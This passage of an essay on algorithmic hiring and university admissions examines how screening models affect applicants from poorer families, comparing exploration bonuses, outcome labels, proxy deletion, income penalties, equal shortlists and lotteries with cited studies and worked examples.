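Some people object to choosing applicants for their effect on later generations because they think applicants earn their places. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan, whom Durlauf introduces in the Stone Center's *Thomas Mulligan Transcript* (2026) as a leading scholar of meritocracy, has argued that people deserve positions for their merit, and he considers most affirmative action unjust. What counts as merit depends on the position, so mathematical skill counts for a doctoral place in physics but not for a place in a football team. On this view, rejecting a better-prepared applicant to benefit someone else's future child ignores the applicant's existing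 claim to the place.

The strength of the objection depends on what earns an applicant a place. If it is ability, Heidari and Kleinberg's policy respects applicants' claims to a place better than a single cut-off, which requires far more ability from disadvantaged applicants. If it is skill, however acquired, the lower cut-off overrides a real claim to a place, and no evidence about later generations will persuade someone who holds this view. Durlauf argues only that people who defend selection by past achievement should be consistent. If they defend it as efficient, they rely on a factual claim about complements, which may be false. If they defend it as a reward, they do not need that claim, but they cannot assume the result is efficient.

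Counting descendants would also favour applicants who expect to have more children, which few people would accept as a reason for admitting anyone. In the model, everyone has exactly one child, which avoids this problem.

### Deciding with little information

Selecting people to maximise future results requires knowing how much each kind of student gains from each kind of college, how employers combine skills, and how much of a parent's success passes to the child, whereas rewarding past achievement requires only grades and test scores. Durlauf admits that economists know little about any of this, and that the information needed grows by an order of magnitude once later generations count. The economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that when consequences are this unpredictable, governments should choose policies on principle, an approach that would favour rewarding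 achievement.

Durlauf thinks this conclusion is too harsh. Economists have developed methods for choosing policies that work acceptably under many different assumptions, and some broad features of a system don't depend on its details. Ignorance also weakens defences of present practice that appeal to efficiency.

Heidari and Kleinberg's result supports one rule that a planner can follow without knowing σ, τ or δ. If two applicants are equally likely to succeed, choosing the disadvantaged one does not reduce expected success now and has some value later, as long as success helps that person's children and richer parents do not cancel the gain by competing harder. Lee, Harvey and colleagues found unstable rankings among university applicants, which suggests that close calls are common in practice. When applicants are not tied, the size of the preference to give does depend on the unknown numbers,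 and an error there could do more harm than the policy does good.

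## Changes that one employer or university can make to its own model

An employer or university can change how its own model affects applicants from poorer families, even if it will never benefit from the gains to later generations. It can change which applicants the model learns from, the outcome it predicts, the objective that training minimises, or the rule that turns scores into job offers or places. Researchers have tested some of these changes on real applications, but most of the tests measured effects by race or sex rather than family background.

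### A bonus for uncertainty

Exploration means selecting some applicants about whom the model is uncertain, to learn how they perform. This addresses the problem of selective labels by providing outcome data that were missing because similar applicants had been rejected.

Suppose a firm has interviewed 200 people with CVs like Adam's and hired 60 of them, and 25 people with CVs like Nina's and hired 6. An ordinary supervised learning model, trained on past examples, gives Adam a 30% chance of being hired and Nina 24%, so Adam gets the interview. An upper-confidence-bound rule instead ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances, here the model's estimate plus 1.96 standard errors. Adam's figure rises to 36% and Nina's to 41%, so Nina now gets the interview. Hers rises more because the firm has interviewed far fewer people like her, which makes its estimate less certain.

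If the firm then interviews 75 more people like Nina and hires 18, the estimate stays at 24%, but the bonus shrinks and their score falls to 32%, below Adam's. If it hires 29 of the 75, the estimate rises to 35%, which is above Adam's score even without a bonus.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied this idea to applicants with many characteristics. Their score is

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 · B, with B = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)).

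Here x lists the applicant's characteristics, x̄ lists their averages, and V adds up how much each characteristic has varied among the people in the training data. An applicant with a rare characteristic gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the firm interviews more people who share it.

The data came from a large American company hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science, where recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs. Li and colleagues trained a supervised model and an exploring model on interviews from 2016 and 2017. Each model chose from the 39,947 applications of the next sixteen months, selecting as many people as the recruiters had.

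| People chosen for interview | Recruiters | Supervised learning | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired after the interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The figures for the models in the last row are estimates, since nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have interviewed. Li and colleagues gave extra weight to the interviewed applicants who most resembled each model's choices. This works if recruiters weren't picking people for strengths that the data didn't record. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people strict recruiters chose did no better than those lenient recruiters chose, so the assumption looks reasonable.

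The 24.3% figure may be too high for a model in daily use. Because the study used old records, the exploring model could learn only from people whom recruiters had interviewed, so its estimates stayed uncertain for longer and the bonuses stayed large. The label was also the company's own hiring decision, so it reflected the interviewers' preferences.

The main difficulty with using the bonus to address parental background is that it goes to any unusual CV. At a firm that has mostly interviewed people from prosperous families, Nina's CV earns a bonus, but so does one that lists polo and a Swiss boarding school. Li and colleagues also had no data on applicants' parents.

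Exploration also does little to correct an error when the model's estimated uncertainty is low. In the earlier retraining example, group B's score stuck at 40%, below the cut-off of 50%. If that score were based on 30 past trainees, the exploration bonus would raise it to about 58%, and the employer would hire some of the group. If it were based on 300, the bonus would raise it to only 46%, and the employer would still hire no one from the group.

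### Predicting what happens after selection

In Cowgill's example, the model learned from the recruiters' rejections because its label counted people the firm never interviewed as failures. Li and colleagues avoided this by training only on people the company interviewed.

A university can go further and predict degree results. British records show what such a model might learn about students' backgrounds. The Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which then funded English universities, compared state-school students with students from fee-charging independent schools who had the same A-level grades. *HEFCE's Blunder* (Smithers, 2015) reprints the council's corrected figures for 2013–14 graduates. The table shows the share who got a first or upper second, the two highest classes of degree.

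| A-level grades | State school | Independent school |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 93% | 93% |
| AAB | 90% | 86% |
| ABB | 87% | 80% |
| BBB | 83% | 75% |
| BBC | 80% | 72% |
| CCC | 70% | 63% |

State-school students with BBC did as well as independent-school students with ABB, whose grades were two steps higher. A model trained on these results, with school type as an input, would therefore score a state-school applicant above an independent-school applicant with the same grades.

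Smithers thinks people have made too much of the lead in degree results that state-school students have over independent-school students with similar grades. Overall, 82% of independent-school graduates got a first or upper second, against 73% from state schools, because the independent-school students arrived with better grades. HEFCE first published these figures the wrong way round, so newspapers reported that state-school students got better degrees. Among students with grades between AAB and CCC, the state-school lead is only three percentage points, and Smithers sees no basis for a general rule.

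That three-point figure understates the gap between applicants with the same grades, which is what an admissions office needs to know when choosing between them. At each combination of grades between AAB and CCC, state-school students lead by four to eight points. The overall gap is smaller because independent-school students cluster at the upper end of the range, which raises their average.

Smithers's argument is better supported at the top grades, where state pupils' lead over private peers disappears. Tes' *State pupils don't outperform private peers at university* (2011) reported a study of Cambridge students that also found no discernible difference. Cambridge may already have allowed for schooling when it chose them, in which case one would expect equal results.

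Type of school is a rough proxy for parental background, and using neighbourhood instead reverses the result. HEFCE's *Differences in degree outcomes* (2014) followed about 132,000 young people who started degrees in 2007–08. Of those with ABB at A level, 77% from the most advantaged neighbourhoods got a first or upper second, compared with 67% from the most deprived. *Tracking the success of contextual offer students* (Burns, Young and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Scotland among students with equal school results. A model given both facts about Nina would probably raise her score for her school and lower it for her postcode.

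### Contextual offers and value added

Many British universities already use contextual admissions, in which they consider an applicant's neighbourhood or school without using a model, and may ask for lower grades. The Sutton Trust's *University contextual admissions evidence review* (2026) concluded that this can widen access without undermining academic standards, although some gaps in attainment remain and the lack of standardised data limits national evaluation.

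Boliver (2025) studied 11,392 students who entered Durham University between 2018 and 2020, about a fifth of them through contextual admission. Times Higher Education's *Contextual offers 'don't set students up to fail', study shows* reports that the contextual entrants had slightly lower pass rates and marks in every year. A substantial proportion of them would not have got in on the standard offer. The share of entrants from state schools still fell from 60.7% to 57.9% over the period, so helping individual applicants did not guarantee a broader intake.

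As in Durlauf's example of the strong and weak students, a model that predicts results ignores how much each student gains. The value added by a place is

P(good degree | gets the place, x) − P(good degree | does not get it, x),

where x is what the university knows about the applicant. Take two applicants with HEFCE's chances of 67% and 77%. Suppose, with invented figures, that without the place their chances would be 45% and 70%. The applicant from the deprived area gains 22 points and the other gains 7. A model trained on degree results would choose the second applicant, and a model trained on value added would choose the first.

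A university's records contain only the first term in the formula, because it does not follow the people it rejects. Regulation may also discourage the change. According to Universities UK's *Contextual admissions* (2026), universities in England are measured and regulated on the outcomes of the students they admit this way. A university that chose the applicants with the most to gain could score worse on that measure.

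### Deleting proxies

Li and colleagues mention an audit of a CV-screening model in which the two characteristics the model favoured most were the name Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Deleting lacrosse from the inputs may not solve the problem, because other inputs can act as proxies for it.

Suppose a model uses the prestige of an applicant's school and the number of unpaid internships, each measured in standard deviations. The two have a correlation of 0.8, and training gives each a weight of 0.3. If the employer removes school prestige and retrains the model, the weight on internships rises to 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54. An applicant one standard deviation above average on both measures had an advantage of 0.60 before the change and has 0.54 after it, so they keep 90% of their advantage.

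Deleting an input can also hurt poorer applicants. Suppose a model predicts degree results from A-level grades and type of school, at a university where half the applicants with BBB come from state schools. With both inputs, it gives the state-school applicants with BBB 83% and the others 75%, as in the table above. Without the type of school, it gives everyone with BBB 79%. If the cut-off is 80%, the state-school applicants no longer get in.

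When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from their exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24% to 14%, still above the share among recruiters' choices. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, and without that common trait as an input, the model rated them as more unusual because of their education and work histories. The expected hiring rate fell slightly. Removing sensitive information from the admissions model that Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims tested also lowered the minority share, and it did not change the advantage of graduates' children.

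### A penalty on scores that reveal parental income

Instead of deleting an input, an employer can let the model use it but make training costlier when scores follow parental income. With a penalty of strength λ, training minimises

average squared error + λ · cov(score, parental income)²,

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities move together.

The table uses an invented model with two uncorrelated inputs, a work sample and unpaid internships. The work sample has a correlation of 0.4 with later performance and 0.1 with parental income. Internships have a correlation of 0.3 with later performance and 0.5 with parental income.

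| Training | Weight on work sample | Weight on internships | Score's correlation with parental income | Score's correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| λ = 5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Internships deleted | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Very large λ | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.33 |

A moderate penalty removes about two fifths of the link between the model's scores and parental income, with little loss of accuracy. Removing the whole link reduces accuracy much more, and the model has to mark people down for having done an internship, which few employers would want to defend. Because the penalty treats skills that parents paid for the same way as connections, it also counteracts the mechanism Comerford and colleagues described, in which rewarding skill accurately raises persistence across generations.

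The employer needs parental income only for the people in the training data, because the trained model scores new applicants without it. A single survey of past applicants could therefore be enough. But if mainly confident or well-off people answered it, the penalty would target the wrong pattern.

### Why equal shortlists fall short

Employers can also keep the model's scores unchanged and constrain which applicants are selected. One rule is to select the same percentage of applicants from each group. A stronger rule, equal selection, is to shortlist the same number from each group, even if one group submitted fewer applications.

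Suppose 300 applicants come from richer families and 100 from poorer ones, with the same spread of ability. The model shortlists the best 30 from each group, and a manager hires 20 people from the shortlist. If the manager judges people exactly as the model does, the hires will be the top 20 of all 400 applicants, about 15 richer and 5 poorer, the same as without equal shortlists. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the model's, about 10 hires will come from each group.

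Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, proved that the benefit of an equal shortlist shrinks as the model's judgement of applicants becomes more like the hiring manager's, even when managers have no bias. They then estimated the effect with records of 799,000 applicants to eight American technology firms. In jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31% of applicants on average. If the shortlist had been half women, they would have made up only 41% of those who passed the first interview. In engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23% and 36%.

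One remedy, complementary screening, adds a second model that predicts the hiring manager's rating. The algorithm still shortlists equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores, but chooses them so that the manager's predicted ratings of the two groups are as close as possible. In simulations, this produced more female hires than any of the six other rules tested, with little loss in the quality of hires. Requiring the shortlist to match the gender mix of the applicant pool reduced the number of women, because recruiters had been shortlisting women at a higher rate than men.

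These simulations used a model in place of a real manager. The records also lacked data on job performance, so Parasurama and Ipeirotis generated artificial quality scores. They warn that real managers might change their behaviour once they knew about the rule.

If the groups are defined by parental background and managers like polish, the second model will learn to predict that taste, and the algorithm will favour the most polished of the poorer applicants over others who are just as able. The algorithm would probably still raise the number of poorer people hired. The employer would also need to know every applicant's parental background to count each group on the shortlist.

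Li and colleagues tested a related rule, which required a supervised model's choices to match the racial mix of applicants. The estimated hiring rate fell from 32% to about 10%. The change in racial mix can't explain the whole drop, because only about a sixth of the interviews moved to a different group. Even if none of the people who gained those interviews had been hired, the rate would have fallen only to about 27%. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, of whom the firm interviewed about six, so the model had to choose roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however many strong Black or Hispanic candidates that batch contained. A university that chooses its whole class at once, or an employer with one large yearly intake, would have much more freedom.

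### Lotteries among close calls

Scores near a cut-off are often too imprecise to justify ranking applicants by them. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, an applicant who scores 59 has about a 39% chance of being better than one who scores 61. The unstable rankings that Lee, Harvey and colleagues found are another sign of this imprecision. A university could therefore admit the clearly strongest applicants, reject the clearly weakest and draw lots among the rest.

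A lottery near the cut-off changes the mix of students less than one might expect. Suppose a university has 1,000 applicants for 100 places. Half the applicants come from poorer families, and they score 0.4 standard deviations lower on average than the rest. The table compares ways of filling the places. In the second to fourth rows, the 50 highest scorers get in automatically, and the next 100 compete for the other 50 places.

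| Rule | Expected share of places going to poorer applicants |
|---|---|
| Top 100 scores | 33% |
| Equal lottery among the next 100 | 34% |
| Lottery that doubles poorer applicants' chances | 42% |
| Poorer applicants first among the next 100 | 52% |
| Lottery for all places among the top 200 | 36% |

A lottery that gives everyone in the draw the same odds preserves most of the gap between richer and poorer applicants, because richer applicants are still a majority of the draw. Preferring disadvantaged applicants when candidates are nearly tied increases mobility far more, and is consistent with Heidari and Kleinberg's result about applicants with equal chances.

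Separate lotteries also spread rejections across more people, whereas a fixed ranking can reject the same people every time, as in the earlier example of a shared hiring model. Because winners and losers differ only by chance, a lottery also lets a university estimate the missing half of the value-added formula, which is how admitted students would have done without admission. The university would have to track the losers for years, however, and with 50 winners a year, it would need nearly eight years of draws to have a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point effect on graduation rates.

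Some applicants would object that their record had earned them a place and the lottery took it away. People who hold Mulligan's view of merit would see the uncertainty of the scores as a reason to measure better. Richer families could also apply to more universities and so enter more draws. The lottery also only moves the arbitrary line, since a tiny difference in score now decides who enters the draw.

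### Costs, data and tests

Employers seldom ask about applicants' parents, so most employers cannot make several of these changes at present. Every organisation would also need some parental data to check whether a change had worked.

| Change | Main cost | Parental data needed to run it | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus | Some weaker interviews while the model learns | None | Race and sex, with past applications |
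| Degree results as the label | Years of waiting for results | None | School type and neighbourhood, in student records without a screening model |
| Value added as the label | Tracing rejected applicants, or running a lottery | None | Invented figures only |
| Deleting proxies | Lower accuracy, sometimes for poorer applicants | Enough to identify the proxies | Race, sex and being a graduate's child |
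| Penalty on predictable background | Lower accuracy, rising steeply as the link nears zero | For past applicants | Invented figures only |
| Equal shortlist | Little effect when managers agree with the model | For every applicant | Sex, with estimates from past applications |
| Complementary screening | A second model, and managers' cooperation | For every applicant | Sex, in simulations |
| Lottery among close calls | Objections from applicants with higher scores | None, unless the draw favours poorer applicants | Invented figures only |
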